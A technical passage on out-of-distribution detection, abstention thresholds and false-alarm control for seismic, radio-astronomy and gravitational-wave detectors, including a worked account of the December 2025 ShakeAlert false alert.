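The method assumes that each class forms a single cloud in feature space and that all the clouds have the same shape, which may not be true of noise from a hundred stations. It also assumes that the features preserve whatever makes an input unusual. A network trained to separate P waves from noise may discard the details that distinguish a P wave from an abrupt glitch, because the task doesn't require them. The glitch would then land in the middle of the P-wave cloud, at a distance of almost zero.

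#### Why low density is a poor test

A developer could flag unfamiliar inputs without using the classifier, by training a generative model to estimate each input's probability density and flagging those with low density. This method can fail badly. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick and colleagues (2019) trained a model on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles, and found that it assigned higher densities to pictures of house numbers than to the kind of photographs it was trained on.

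A simple noise model shows how this can happen. Suppose a record contains 9,003 independent values, each with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The log density of a record is then

$$\log p(x) = -\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{i=1}^{9003} x_i^2 + \text{constant}$$

In ordinary noise, the squared values add up to about 9,003, which lowers the log density by about 4,500. If a dead sensor returns only zeros, the sum is zero and the record gets the highest density the model can assign. Nearly everything the station records is ordinary noise because there are vastly more possible noisy records than flat ones, but the density at a single point does not reflect how many there are.

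Flagging unusually high densities as well as unusually low ones would catch the dead sensor. But in this model the density depends only on the sum of squares, so a pure electronic hum with a standard deviation of 1 has the same density as ordinary noise and would pass. More realistic models can distinguish hum from noise, but they can still assign high densities to unfamiliar inputs, as happened with the house numbers.

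### Disagreement and reconstruction error

An ensemble is a group of networks trained separately on the same task. The familiar data force them to give similar answers there, while on unfamiliar inputs each is free to answer differently. Thorossian proposes the variance of their outputs as a measure of uncertainty. For $M$ networks with outputs $f_m(x)$ and an average of $\bar{y}(x)$, it is

$$\mathrm{Var}(x) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \big(f_m(x) - \bar{y}(x)\big)^2$$

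If five pickers score a wave 0.95, 0.90, 0.85, 0.20 and 0.10, the average is 0.60 and the variance is 0.137. If all five score it 0.60, the average is the same but the variance is zero, so a user who sees only the average can't tell the two cases apart. Agreement on 0.60 suggests an ordinary but difficult record, while the split suggests that the training data did not determine the answer.

The method fails when the networks all give the same wrong answer, for example because their shared training data has faulty labels. They will also all classify tremor as noise if their outputs drift towards the average training label. *Known Meets Unknown* (2025) reports a related limit for uncertainty measured by slightly altering a single network's parameters. When unknown inputs closely resemble a known class, the alterations barely change the output, and the uncertainties of known and unknown inputs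 overlap. An ensemble of five networks also needs about five times the computation of a single network.

An autoencoder is a network that compresses its input and then rebuilds it. After training on familiar data, it should rebuild similar inputs well and strange ones badly, so the reconstruction error can serve as a measure of strangeness. Skotnica, Pecha and colleagues (2025), in *Machine learning approaches to seismic event classification in the Ostrava region*, used this method to find damaged records in a Czech seismic archive from 1992 to 2002. They trained an autoencoder on windows of 256 samples from records with hand-marked P waves. For each window $w$ and its reconstruction $\hat{w}$, they computed

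$$s(w) = \frac{1}{3 \times 256}\sum_{t=1}^{256}\sum_{c=1}^{3} \big|\hat{w}_{t,c} - w_{t,c}\big|$$

where $t$ runs over the samples and $c$ over the three components. They set the threshold so that about 1% of clean windows would exceed it, and rejected a record if even its worst window did.

Judging a record by its worst window rejects good records much more often than the 1% rate for single windows. A record of 8,192 samples contains 125 overlapping windows. If their errors were independent, 72% of good records would have at least one window above the threshold. Overlapping windows tend to have similar errors, so the real share would be lower, but it could still be far above 1%. A threshold should therefore be calibrated on the unit that the system accepts or rejects, which here is the whole record.

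Reconstruction error also depends on how easy an input is to compress. An autoencoder may rebuild a flat or slowly drifting trace almost perfectly even if it was never trained on one, but it can't rebuild the random part of ordinary noise.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction turns any of these scores into a decision with a known error rate, provided that one assumption holds. Singh, Moncrieff and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty quantification for probabilistic machine learning in earth observation using conformal prediction*, describe the steps. A developer trains a model and then runs it on a separate calibration set of $n$ labelled examples. Each example receives a nonconformity score, such as 1 minus the softmax score of the true class. For a tolerated error rate $\alpha$, the cutoff is the calibration score with rank

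$$\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$$

counting from the smallest. For a new input, the program returns the set of all classes whose nonconformity scores do not exceed the cutoff.

With 99 calibration examples and $\alpha = 0.1$, the cutoff is the 90th smallest calibration score. If the cutoff is 0.7, the program returns every class with a softmax score of at least 0.3. Softmax scores of 0.84, 0.11 and 0.05 for P, S and noise give the set {P}, while 0.45, 0.40 and 0.15 give {P, S}. An accurate model might have a cutoff of 0.4, so a class would need a softmax score of at least 0.6. Scores of 0.45, 0.40 and 0.15 would then give an empty set. Singh and colleagues suggest returning no prediction when the set is empty, for instance when a satellite image still contains patches of cloud, and referring cases to a person when the set is too large to be useful.

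On average, the set contains the true class at least 90% of the time. This guarantee requires exchangeability, meaning that the calibration examples and the new input could swap places without changing the probabilities. In a test on Google's global land-cover maps, Singh and colleagues used 80% of 409 labelled images for calibration and the rest for testing. The sets contained the true class 89% of the time, close to the target of 90%. But they had split the images at random, which makes exchangeability very likely to hold.

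An OOD input violates exchangeability by definition, so conformal prediction loses its guarantee when an operator most needs it. The standard guarantee does not hold under shift, although Thorossian calls the method attractive for monitoring "under shift" because of its explicit guarantees. Singh and colleagues measured uncertainty on familiar kinds of data and did not test whether the method detects OOD images. If the true class is not one the network can output, as with tremor and PhaseNet, no prediction set can contain it, and a confident network will still return a set with one wrong class.

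*Inductive Conformal Prediction for Guaranteed Class-Label Coverage in Object Detection* points out that the guarantee is also an average over all inputs. This average can hide failures on rare events. At the modern Czech station that Skotnica and colleagues studied, 153 of 20,410 catalogued events, or 0.75%, were natural earthquakes. A program with a 5% error allowance could get every earthquake wrong and still meet its guarantee. Calibrating each class separately prevents this, but it requires enough examples of each.

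For abstention, a more useful version calibrates the strangeness of the input instead of the class. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Should Use Conformal Prediction (and Vice-versa?)* (2024) recommends bringing the two fields together. Let $a(x)$ be any measure of strangeness, such as energy or reconstruction error, and $a_1, \dots, a_n$ its values on familiar calibration inputs. The conformal p-value is

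$$p(x) = \frac{1 + \#\{i : a_i \ge a(x)\}}{n + 1}$$

If 4 of 999 calibration windows are at least as strange as the new one, $p$ is 5/1,000, or 0.005. A system that flags every input with $p \le 0.01$ will flag at most about 1% of familiar inputs on average. This limits false alarms but doesn't guarantee that the system will flag any unfamiliar inputs. If $a(x)$ does not respond to tremor, the p-values for tremor will look like those of familiar inputs.

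### What no score can promise

Fang and colleagues (2022), in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, proved that a better method can't always close this gap. If familiar and unfamiliar inputs can overlap, then in general no algorithm that trains only on familiar data can come close to the best possible performance whatever the unfamiliar data turn out to be.

For example, suppose a certain glitch sometimes produces exactly the same record as a P wave. Whether the system should accept or flag that record depends on how often the glitch occurs. The familiar data contain no information about this, so an algorithm that makes the best choice for a station with few glitches will make the wrong one for a station with many.

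Fang and colleagues also proved that learning can fail even when familiar and unfamiliar inputs don't overlap, if the algorithm has too limited a set of models to choose from. Their positive results require restrictions, such as a finite number of possible inputs, no overlap between familiar and unfamiliar inputs, and sufficiently flexible models. So OOD detection is possible when something limits what the unfamiliar inputs can be. A developer who claims that a score works should be able to state that limit, such as "glitches from this type of digitiser" or "signals with no sharp onset".

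This also explains why rankings of methods are a weak guide. ODIN's 4.3% and the energy score's advantage on plant images both come from particular pairs of familiar and unfamiliar data, and other pairs could reverse the order. There is little evidence from sensors. Imran notes that none of the radio-search systems cited in that preprint uses the highest softmax score, ODIN, feature distance or energy. The EEG benchmark offers a practical way to get more evidence: it treats four seizure types, each with at least 12 patients, as known, and keeps four rarer types out of training to serve as unknowns. A volcano observatory could do the same with its rarer event types, and would learn more from that than from results on photographs.

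### When the unfamiliar input is the discovery

Skotnica and colleagues used reconstruction error to discard damaged records. *Towards an anomaly detection pipeline for gravitational waves at the Einstein Telescope* (2025) instead uses it to look for signals. It trains an autoencoder on noise from a simulated future detector and treats a large error as a possible gravitational wave.

Discarding flagged records can remove many of the events of greatest interest. Besides the autoencoder, Skotnica and colleagues screened the Czech archive with simple rules for clipping and dead channels, a clustering step that marked the smaller of two groups as corrupted, and a requirement that PhaseNet find a clear P wave. These steps removed about half of the records of mining tremors but 85% of the records of natural earthquakes, the class of greatest interest for monitoring the region. Only 1,864 of the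 12,580 natural earthquake records remained.

Much of that loss was justified. Skotnica and colleagues report that many records of distant earthquakes were fragments without the P wave. But the clustering step would treat any rare kind of record as damaged if its frequencies differed enough from the rest, and PhaseNet is known to miss P waves from distant earthquakes. The published counts don't separate damaged records from unusual ones, so readers can't tell from them how many intact records were lost this way.

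#### Removing what is common

Radio astronomers can keep unfamiliar signals and discard common ones. In *Anomaly Detection and Radio-frequency Interference Classification with Unsupervised Learning*, Jacobson-Bell, Croft and colleagues (2024) started with 1.9 million hits from observations of 97 nearby galaxies. They described each hit with 13 numbers, including its frequency, drift rate, brightness and width. They used the HDBSCAN clustering algorithm to group similar hits and discarded the large groups, assuming these were radio-frequency interference. Hits that belonged to no group stayed in the search. Eight rounds removed 93.1% of the hits and reduced the number of false events, meaning hits that appeared only when the telescope pointed at the target, from 288 to 2.

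They also injected 100 artificial signals. The standard search recovered 86 of them as events without clustering and 69 with it, a loss of about 20%. Clustering removed only 11% of the injected hits, but an event needs a hit in all three ON recordings, so removing any one of them loses the event.

Even the figure of 69 applies only to signals of an expected kind, because the injections were very bright drifting lines. To protect such lines, the researchers had added 100 similar "seed" signals to every batch of data and kept any real hit that the algorithm grouped with them. A signal of another shape lacks this protection and should, in principle, survive as an outlier, but Jacobson-Bell and colleagues have not yet measured which anomalies the method keeps and leave that to future work. Imran makes the same point about a 2026 filter that lost none of 294 simulated signals, all of them transmissions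 at a single frequency.

Jacobson-Bell and colleagues tried ranking the remaining outliers by their distance from the nearest ordinary hit, but this did not significantly improve the recovery of injected signals. The most unusual hit in a radio recording may be interference rather than a signal of interest.

#### Ranking instead of discarding

Pardo, Poznanski and colleagues (2025), in *Using anomaly detection to search for technosignatures in Breakthrough Listen observations*, searched about 100 billion sets of six recordings but could inspect only thousands. They first compared the recordings in each set pair by pair, and used 1.28 million simulated signals to learn what the comparisons look like when a signal appears only in the ON recordings. This left about a million candidates.

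They then ranked these with two scores. The frequency score is high if few other candidates have a similar frequency, since a crowded frequency suggests RFI. The similarity score is high if the ON recordings resemble each other more than they resemble the OFF recordings, as they should if a transmitter near the star persists. To find out whether the scores helped, the researchers looked at samples chosen in different ways and counted how many candidates survived a quick look:

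| How Pardo and colleagues chose the sample | Share that survived a quick look |
|---|---|
| At random | under 3% |
| By frequency score | about 7% |
| By similarity score | about 14% |
| By both scores together | about 22% |

The random sample makes this result convincing because it shows how much the ranking adds. Still, the percentages measure only how often a candidate deserved a second look. About 2,000 of the roughly 20,000 candidates got a second look, and all of those turned out to be RFI or instrumental noise.

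Nobody knows how many real signals the procedure would lose. Pardo and colleagues argue that any estimate would depend on which signals they chose to simulate, which is the bias they were trying to avoid. Worryingly, none of the eight promising candidates from a 2023 machine-learning search reached the inspection stage here. Two failed the initial comparison, three were in the noisiest 5% of observations, which the researchers had discarded, and three ranked in the top few percent but not high enough to be inspected. This shows that two reasonable definitions of "interesting" can produce completely different lists, though it doesn't prove that the procedure missed anything, because none of the eight was a confirmed transmission.

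#### Sending flags to people

A system can avoid much of this conflict by separating the decision not to interpret an input from the decision to delete it. When a phase picker abstains, the catalogue should record that the window is uninterpreted, because an empty entry would look like quiet ground. The raw data should be kept so that someone can re-examine them. Thorossian recommends sending such cases to an analyst or falling back on a conservative traditional detector, which could at least detect ground motion.

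Analysts' time is limited, so it helps to sort flags by their likely cause. The simple rules in the Czech study can help with this by marking a record if more than 40% of its samples are zero, if one component is over ten times stronger than another, or if the components have very different frequency content. Marked records can go to a technician. Unmarked records with a high strangeness score are more likely to contain something new in the ground, so an analyst should see them first. Clustering can reduce the work further by letting an analyst look at a few members of a group instead of all 500.

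Analysts should also check a random sample of the windows that the system did not flag. Otherwise, they could miss a new kind of signal that the score consistently rates as familiar. If 300 such windows contain no errors, the error rate among unflagged windows is probably below 1%.

### Choosing the abstention threshold

The threshold should be set using familiar data that the model did not train on. The EEG benchmark uses recordings from patients held out of training, and the seismic equivalent is to hold out whole stations and periods. Setting the threshold on random windows from the training stations would make familiar data look too uniform, and the system would flag ordinary records from new sites.

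The threshold usually depends on how many flags analysts can review. A station that records in 30-second windows produces 2,880 of them a day. Flagging 1% of familiar windows means about 29 needless flags a day, or about 350 across a network of twelve stations. If the analysts can review only 50 a day, the system can flag no more than about 0.14% of familiar windows. With conformal p-values, a rate that low requires at least 700 calibration windows, and a stable estimate requires several thousand. Merging consecutive flags into one case allows a looser threshold, because a single storm can fill hundreds of windows.

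A developer then has to test the chosen threshold on event types held out of training, known glitches and injected signals to measure what it catches. A threshold that produces a manageable number of false alarms may well flag only a third of tremor windows. The developer would then need a better score or a dedicated tremor detector, because raising the standard for "familiar" would catch more tremor but also flag more ordinary noise than the analysts could review.

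### Watching for gradual drift

An analyst can review a single strange window, but a slow change across thousands of windows can make the whole system unreliable even if no single window looks odd. Thorossian recommends tracking a rolling OOD score and monthly changes in performance. If 1% of windows at a station had $p \le 0.01$ during calibration and 3% do six months later, something has changed. Neighbouring windows are not independent, so operators should compare such a rise with the station's normal variation between days and seasons rather than use a formula that assumes independent samples.

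The reference period should stay fixed. If software recalibrates the threshold every week on the latest data, the share of flagged windows will remain near 1% however much the signals change. This would be dangerous at a volcano, because the system would gradually start to classify tremor that builds up over two months as familiar.

Some kinds of drift don't show up in the inputs' strangeness at all. Thorossian distinguishes three:

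| Kind of drift | Example | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift: the inputs change, but the right answer for a given input does not | New background noise from a road | A rising share of flagged windows, if the score responds to the noise |
| Prior shift: the mix of classes changes | A swarm of small earthquakes | A change in how often the detector reports each class |
| Concept drift: the right answer for a given input changes | The process that produces tremor evolves | Errors on freshly labelled records |

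Because of concept drift, a station needs new labels regularly, even if only for a few dozen windows a month. Those labels also show whether a flagged change matters, since a road may change the noise without affecting the picks.

Planned changes are easier to handle than gradual ones because operators know the date. For example, the modern Czech station switched to a new digitiser in March 2011. Skotnica and colleagues found that a model trained only on the 1990s archive failed on this station's records, while a model trained on both the archive and the station's records worked on both. An operator who replaces an instrument should stop using the old calibration that day, collect new familiar data, and send more of the detector's output to analysts until the new threshold is ready.

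## Setting the detection threshold when real events are rare

When one window in a hundred contains an event, a detector with a recall of 0.90 and a false positive rate of 1% is right in about half of its detections. Most searches look for much rarer events, and at the same false positive rate nearly all their detections would be false.

Suppose that a share $\pi$ of all windows contain an event, and that a detector has recall $r$ and false positive rate $f$. Of $N$ windows, $N\pi$ contain an event, and the detector reports $rN\pi$ of those. The other $N(1-\pi)$ windows produce $fN(1-\pi)$ false reports. Dividing the true reports by all reports gives the precision, and $N$ cancels:

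$$\text{precision} = \frac{r\pi}{r\pi + f(1-\pi)}$$

In a search of 115 million windows, ten of which contain a real signal, a detector with a recall of 0.985 and a false positive rate of 1% would find nearly all ten signals and produce about 1.15 million false reports. Its precision would be about 0.0009%, or one real signal in roughly 117,000 reports.

The detector's accuracy, the share of windows it classifies correctly, is still 99%. A program that never reported anything would have an accuracy above 99.99999%, so Imran used recall and the false positive rate instead.

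Better recall would barely help, since the detector already finds almost every event. For half its reports to be real, the false positive rate would have to fall to about one in 12 million windows. Confirming that rate with 95% confidence would take about 35 million event-free windows with no false reports.

The false positive rate also depends on what the event-free windows contain. If the drifting interference that triggered Imran's detector 62.7% of the time appeared in 5% of recordings, the detector's overall false positive rate would rise from about 1% to about 4%.

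### The search of 820 stars

The recall of 0.985 and the 115 million windows come from *A deep-learning search for technosignatures of 820 nearby stars* (Ma, Ng and colleagues, 2023), a search for transmitters in 480 hours of recordings from the Green Bank telescope. An autoencoder reduced each recording to eight numbers. A random forest, a set of 1,000 decision trees that vote, then used those numbers to decide whether a signal appeared only when the telescope pointed at the star.

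On 24,000 simulated examples, half of which contained a signal, the system had a recall of 0.985 and a precision of 0.993, which imply a false positive rate of about 0.7%. Even if it had made no false reports on the 12,000 signal-free examples, its true false positive rate could still have been 0.025%, or about 29,000 false reports in the search's 115 million windows.

| Stage of the search | Number left | Share of windows |
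|---|---|---|
| Overlapping windows searched | about 115 million | 100% |
| Signals of interest | 2,917,789 | 2.5% |
| After frequency filtering and a threshold of 0.9 | 20,515 | 0.018% |
| After visual inspection | 8 | 0.000007% |
| Similar signals on re-observation | 0 | 0% |

The system flagged 2.9 million windows, or 2.5% of the total. This is more than three times the rate implied by the test, assuming both figures refer to the same threshold. The number of separate signals is smaller, because neighbouring windows overlap by half and can contain the same signal. Nearly 10% of the flagged windows came from about 1% of the observations, which had heavy interference.

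Ma and colleagues offer several explanations for the excess. They built all their training examples on 14,711 background recordings from only three observations. Real interference is more varied and often very bright, so the model may sometimes have responded to the background instead of the signal. They also had no real extraterrestrial signals to train on, and adding simulated ones may have changed the recordings' statistics in ways the model learned to recognise. Such a shortcut would have improved the test results too, because the test signals were made the same way. The researchers did not measure how much each cause contributed.

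To reduce the number of reports, they discarded 13 slices of the radio band that each had more than 35,000 reports, about 65 MHz in total. They also kept only signals with a score above 0.9. Both steps can lose real signals, and the first removes every signal in those slices, however clear.

The researchers then looked at all 20,515 remaining plots. They rejected some narrow drifting signals because the drift rate changed between recordings, although they acknowledge that a real transmitter could behave this way. Eight signals from five stars passed. The researchers observed the five stars again on 21 May 2022, and none of the 72 events the system reported resembled the eight signals.

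The original recordings dated from 2016, so a transmitter could have stopped in the meantime. Ma and colleagues conclude that the signals were not persistent but make no definite claim about their origin. The team also described the failed re-detections in The Conversation. Team member Danny Price thought the eight signals were probably rare cases of radio interference, according to Futurism's *Making Waves*.

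#### A later search of the same stars

*A Novel Technosignature Search in the Breakthrough Listen Green Bank Telescope Archive* (Painter, Croft and colleagues, 2024) searched recordings of 2,623 stars without a neural network. It used kurtosis, a measure of how many extreme values a set of numbers contains, to find narrow frequency ranges that differed from plain noise only when the telescope pointed at the target.

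Their method flagged all five of the earlier stars but missed three of the eight signals. One was too weak, and the other two were at frequencies the researchers had excluded because of heavy interference. The researchers found about 20 other signals of similar shape and quality from the same two stars as the missed signals, which makes those three seem less unusual and more likely to be interference.

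The number of possible signals in Painter and colleagues' search fell much as it did in the 2023 search. They started with 24,368,715 frequency blocks that probably contained some kind of signal. The kurtosis test left 175,160, further filters left 14,168, and visual inspection left 75 candidates. They attribute all 75 to human interference, in several cases because a signal with the same drift rate also appeared in recordings of a different star. A simple statistical test can therefore produce as many false reports as a neural network when real signals are this rare or absent.

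### Measuring false alarms with shifted data

Researchers can run a detector on real background and count the false reports, instead of inferring their number from the detector's scores. But it is hard to find background that certainly contains no events. *A Search For Gravitational Waves from Perturbed Black Hole Ringdowns* (2009) notes that physicists can't switch off the source of gravitational waves or point the instrument away from it.

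With two detectors, physicists can use time shifts. A gravitational wave travels at the speed of light, so it reaches LIGO's two sites, about 3,000 km apart, within about 10 milliseconds of each other. If physicists shift one site's data by several seconds, the signals from a real wave no longer line up. Any coincidence in the shifted data is almost certainly accidental, provided that real waves are rare. Physicists then repeat the search with many different shifts. *Ameliorating transient noise bursts in gravitational-wave searches for intermediate-mass black holes* (2024) describes shifting the data "on a ring", which means that data pushed past the end of the record return at the beginning.

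The number of accidental coincidences gives a false alarm rate, which counts false reports per unit of time instead of per window. For a candidate with a given ranking, *Systematic errors in estimation of gravitational-wave candidate significance* (2016) estimates it as

$$\text{FAR} = \frac{n_b}{T_b}$$

where $n_b$ is the number of background coincidences that rank higher than the candidate and $T_b$ is the total duration of the shifted data. If false alarms occur independently, the chance of at least one in a search of length $T$ is

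$$P = 1 - e^{-\text{FAR} \times T}$$

For example, if two coincidences in 1,000 years of shifted data rank higher than a candidate, the candidate's false alarm rate is one per 500 years. The chance that noise alone would produce a candidate ranked that high in a six-month search is about 0.1%.

Shifting 15 days of data in steps of 0.1 seconds gives about 13 million versions, which together provide more than 500,000 years of background. That is enough to measure a false alarm rate of one in 200,000 years, according to *Improving the Detection of Gravitational-Wave Signals in Real Time* (2025).

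*Leveraging waveform complexity for confident detection of gravitational waves* (2015) shows how much a search can gain from ranking its coincidences. It used 30,000 time shifts to create 1,896 years of background. Glitches were expected to coincide at the two LIGO sites about every 100 seconds, but only 500 coincidences in that background passed the first program's threshold, or about one every four years. A second program then compared how well a common signal and separate glitches explained each one. The highest-ranked background event scored about 19 on a logarithmic scale. Judging by this background, noise would produce a higher score less than about once in 1,896 years.

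#### Where time shifts fail

When noise affects two detectors at the same moment, a time shift separates its two traces so that they no longer coincide. LIGO once ran two detectors, H1 and H2, side by side at Hanford, where one disturbance could affect both. *A Search For Gravitational Waves from Perturbed Black Hole Ringdowns* therefore warns that time shifts underestimate the rate of false coincidences for this pair.

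*On the background estimation by time slides* (2009) shows that adding more time shifts eventually stops reducing the variance of the background estimate. The remaining variance depends on how often each detector triggers and how closely in time two triggers must match. It persists because every shift reuses the same recordings. One exceptionally loud glitch, for instance, can pair with a different weak glitch in each of thousands of shifts.

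For the same reason, 200,000 years of shifted data contain only the kinds of noise that occurred during the original 15 days. If a new type of glitch appears later, physicists have to measure the background again.

Researchers in other fields can adapt the idea. A seismologist could shift each station's picks by a different number of hours and count how many "earthquakes" the association software still finds. As with H1 and H2, this count would miss false events caused by a storm that shakes several stations at once. Radio astronomers could swap the roles of the ON and OFF recordings, because a signal that appears only when the telescope points away from a star can't come from that star.

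### What a neural network's score leaves out

Gebhard and colleagues argue that a neural network alone can't establish the statistical significance of a gravitational-wave detection, which depends on how rarely noise would produce a candidate as strong. A false positive rate describes the network's performance on a whole dataset. If the network reports only "signal" or "no signal", a faint candidate and a very loud one get the same false positive rate, although noise resembles the faint one far more often.

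They also point out that the network's output depends on the mix of examples in its training data. They used three examples with a signal for every one without, which helps with training, but signals are much rarer in a real recording. A physicist also can't directly convert a false positive rate per window into a rate per hour, because a network usually scans a long recording in overlapping windows, and one glitch can trigger several of them.

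The first objection applies to yes-or-no outputs. A physicist could avoid it by ranking candidates by score, running the network on time-shifted data, and calculating significance from the background count. This would take a lot of computation with Gebhard and colleagues' network, which processes both detectors' data together and so would have to analyse every shifted version from scratch. With 30,000 shifts like those in the 2015 work, it would have to analyse 1,896 years of data. Ranking candidates by the raw output would also be better, because the sigmoid gives many strong candidates almost the same score, close to 1.

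Gebhard and colleagues recommend using the network to find moments that slower methods should examine. They could trade recall for fewer false positives by adjusting the threshold and how much they smoothed the output. One setting found 86% of the injected signals with a false positive about every 40 minutes, half as often as at the default setting. That is still about 13,000 false positives a year, when the catalogue at the time contained only eleven real mergers.

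#### How PyCBC ranks candidates

PyCBC, a program for finding mergers, ranks candidates and estimates their significance in separate steps. It compares the data from each detector with many simulated waveforms, a technique called matched filtering, and records a trigger wherever the match is strong enough. It then checks whether each trigger fits the waveform in detail and lowers its rank if it doesn't, which helps keep glitches from ranking highly. Next it pairs triggers from different detectors that match the same waveform at compatible times.

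PyCBC gives each pair a combined rank. In the version described by *Systematic errors in estimation of gravitational-wave candidate significance*, it squares the two adjusted signal strengths, adds them and takes the square root, so strengths of 8 and 6 give a rank of 10. The rank has no meaning by itself, and PyCBC's developers regularly adjust the formula. PyCBC uses time shifts to find how often noise produces a rank of 10 or more, and assigns the false alarm rate from that. *Improving the Detection of Gravitational-Wave Signals in Real Time* describes the same final step, so this method was still in use in 2025.

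A neural network could supply part of such a ranking. With a poor ranking, the search would find fewer real events at a given false alarm rate, but the time shifts would still measure that rate correctly for the noise in the recording.

### Weighing false alarms against missed events

The best threshold also depends on what each kind of error costs. Let $p$ be the probability that an event is real, given the available evidence. Acting on a false alarm costs $C_F$, and failing to act on a real event costs $C_M$. The expected cost of acting is then $(1-p)\,C_F$, and the expected cost of doing nothing is $p\,C_M$. Acting is cheaper when $(1-p)\,C_F < p\,C_M$, which rearranges to

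$$p > \frac{C_F}{C_F + C_M}$$

If missing an event is 50 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is a 1/51 probability that the event is real, or about 2%. At that probability, 50 out of 51 alarms would be false, and together they would be as bad as missing the one real event.

The same signal can justify one action but not another. If missing a transmitter would be a million times worse than wasting a glance at a plot, a one-in-a-million chance that the plot shows a transmitter is enough to justify the glance. Looking at 20,515 plots can therefore make sense even if nearly all of them show interference.

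Announcing a discovery requires a much higher probability. If a false announcement would do 99 times as much harm as failing to announce a real discovery, $p$ would have to exceed 99%. *The First Decade of Breakthrough Listen* (MacMahon and Czech, 2026) describes how the project handled BLC1, the first signal to pass all the filters it used at the time. The team reconsidered what evidence a claim of discovery would need and reanalysed the data. They found similar signals when the telescope pointed elsewhere and concluded that BLC1 was of human origin.

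#### Why a score can't simply replace the probability

The cost rule requires the probability that an event is real, and a detector's score can be very different from it. Suppose a developer trains a detector on equal numbers of windows with and without events, and its scores are well calibrated for that mix. In use, only a share $\pi$ of windows contain an event. The score $s$ then has to be corrected:

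$$\frac{p}{1-p} = \frac{s}{1-s} \times \frac{\pi}{1-\pi}$$

If one window in 10,000 contains an event, a score of 0.99 corresponds to a probability of only about 1%. That is below the 2% threshold, so the operator should act only on scores above about 0.995. An operator who applied the 2% threshold directly to the scores would act on windows with a score of 0.02, where the probability of an event is about two in a million.

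The correction accounts for a change in how common events are, but not for unfamiliar inputs. Suppose a new kind of interference regularly scores 0.999. The formula gives a probability of about 9%, so the operator would act every time the interference appeared, even though none of those windows contained an event. Imran notes that trained networks also tend to be overconfident, in which case even the scores for familiar inputs need correcting.

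Operators can check calibration by reviewing past reports and counting how many in each range of scores were real. If the scores are calibrated, about 20 of every 1,000 reports given a 2% probability should be real, and a busy earthquake network could collect that many reports. This check isn't possible in a search for extraterrestrial transmitters, because nobody has confirmed one.

A false alarm rate alone doesn't give the probability that a candidate is real. Suppose noise produces a candidate above a certain rank once in 100 years. About 99% of such candidates are real if real events above that rank occur once a year, but only about 1% are if real events occur once in 10,000 years. Gravitational-wave physicists can estimate the rate of real events from the mergers they have already found. Radio astronomers have no such estimate for extraterrestrial transmitters. They can measure how often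 interference passes their filters and choose a threshold that leaves a manageable number of candidates, but any probability they assign to a candidate depends on an assumption about how common transmitters are.

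## Checking automatic detections before they become alerts

A detection that passes the threshold should pass several other checks before an agency warns anyone. Software can check whether the instruments were working, whether enough stations recorded the event, whether the arrival times fit one source, whether the size and location are plausible, and whether the waves came from a known distant earthquake. If there is time, a person can then review the result. Agencies have recently issued false earthquake alerts when one of these checks failed or was missing.

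Officials have not attributed any of these alerts to a machine-learning model. The AI Incident Database's *インシデント 1303* (Incident 1303) classifies the system behind a false alert in Nevada as AI, but the agency that runs it attributes the alert to faulty equipment, local noise and inadequate safeguards. The alerts are still useful to people who build learned detectors because they show how an automatic system, learned or rule-based, can misclassify inputs outside the range its designers planned for.

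### Instrument health

On the morning of 4 December 2025, phones in California and Nevada received a warning about a magnitude 5.9 earthquake near Carson City, Nevada, that had not happened. The warning came from ShakeAlert, the early-warning system that the US Geological Survey (USGS) operates for California, Oregon and Washington. ShakeAlert also uses data from Nevada because people in California can feel Nevada earthquakes, according to a New York Times article on the website of California congressman Kevin Mullin's office.

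USGS's *New details about the ShakeAlert System False Alert Delivery* (2026) traces the alert to five seismometers. Three produced false readings because communications between Reno and ShakeAlert's processing centres had malfunctioned. The fourth was faulty, and the fifth, in an urban area, had picked up local noise. Christie Rowe, director of the Nevada Seismological Laboratory, had earlier suggested that a faulty power system at one station was probably to blame, according to SFist.

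Software can look for such faults with simple rules like those used on the Czech archive before it counts a station's pick. It can also check for late data and clock errors. Four of the five Nevada stations had faulty equipment or links, so excluding them would have left one noisy urban station.

A strong earthquake can also cause the same symptoms by clipping records, cutting the power and breaking data links. A program that ignores every station with a fault could therefore lose its best evidence during the worst shaking. Judging a station by its condition before the suspected event is safer. A link that was already dropping data an hour earlier deserves less trust than one that failed two seconds after a clear P wave. This check would have helped in Nevada only if the faults had begun well before the alert.

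### Agreement among stations

Requiring several stations to agree is a very strong check if their errors are independent. Suppose that each of ten stations makes a false pick in 0.1% of 30-second windows. The chance that exactly $k$ of them do so in the same window is

$$P(k) = \binom{10}{k}\,(0.001)^k\,(0.999)^{10-k}$$

There are 210 ways to choose four stations out of ten, and the chance that a particular four all err in the same window is about one in a trillion. The chance that four or more err together is therefore about $2.1 \times 10^{-10}$ per window, since cases with five or more errors add almost nothing. With 2,880 windows a day, this happens about once in 4,500 years.

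| Stations that must agree | Expected false coincidences |
|---|---|
| 1 | 29 a day |
| 2 | one every 8 days |
| 3 | one every 8 years |
| 4 | one every 4,500 years |
| 5 | one every 3.8 million years |

The result is very sensitive to each station's error rate. If each station produces a false pick in 1% of windows instead of 0.1%, four of them do so together about once every six months. A learned picker that finds more earthquakes but also makes ten times as many false picks could therefore cause almost 10,000 times as many false coincidences.

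Simultaneous errors also become more frequent as a network grows. ShakeAlert has nearly 1,700 stations, or about 170 groups of ten. If each group behaved like the one in the example, four stations in the same group would err together somewhere in the network about once in 27 years, which would still be an excellent record for an alert system.

#### Errors with a shared cause

Three of the five false readings in Nevada came from the same communications problem, so the errors at the five stations were not independent and came from at most three separate faults. In the example, three independent errors coincide once in eight years, compared with once in 3.8 million years for five.

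Persistent faults make coincidences even more likely. Suppose a bad link makes three of the ten stations produce false picks in every window for a whole day. Four stations would then agree whenever any of the other seven made a false pick, which would happen about 20 times that day.

One remedy is to count independent groups instead of individual stations, with all the stations on one link counted as one group. The Nevada readings would then have counted as three groups, too few under a rule that required four. But the same rule could delay the warning of a real earthquake near Reno if most of the nearby stations shared a link. Software could limit such delays by grouping stations only while their link shows signs of trouble.

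A distant earthquake breaks the independence assumption even when all the equipment works, because its waves can cause false detections at several stations. Suppose that waves from 50 strong distant earthquakes cross the ten stations each year, and that each station has a 10% chance of misclassifying each earthquake as local. The chance that at least four stations misclassify the same earthquake is about 1.3%, so the network would report a false local earthquake about once every 19 months.

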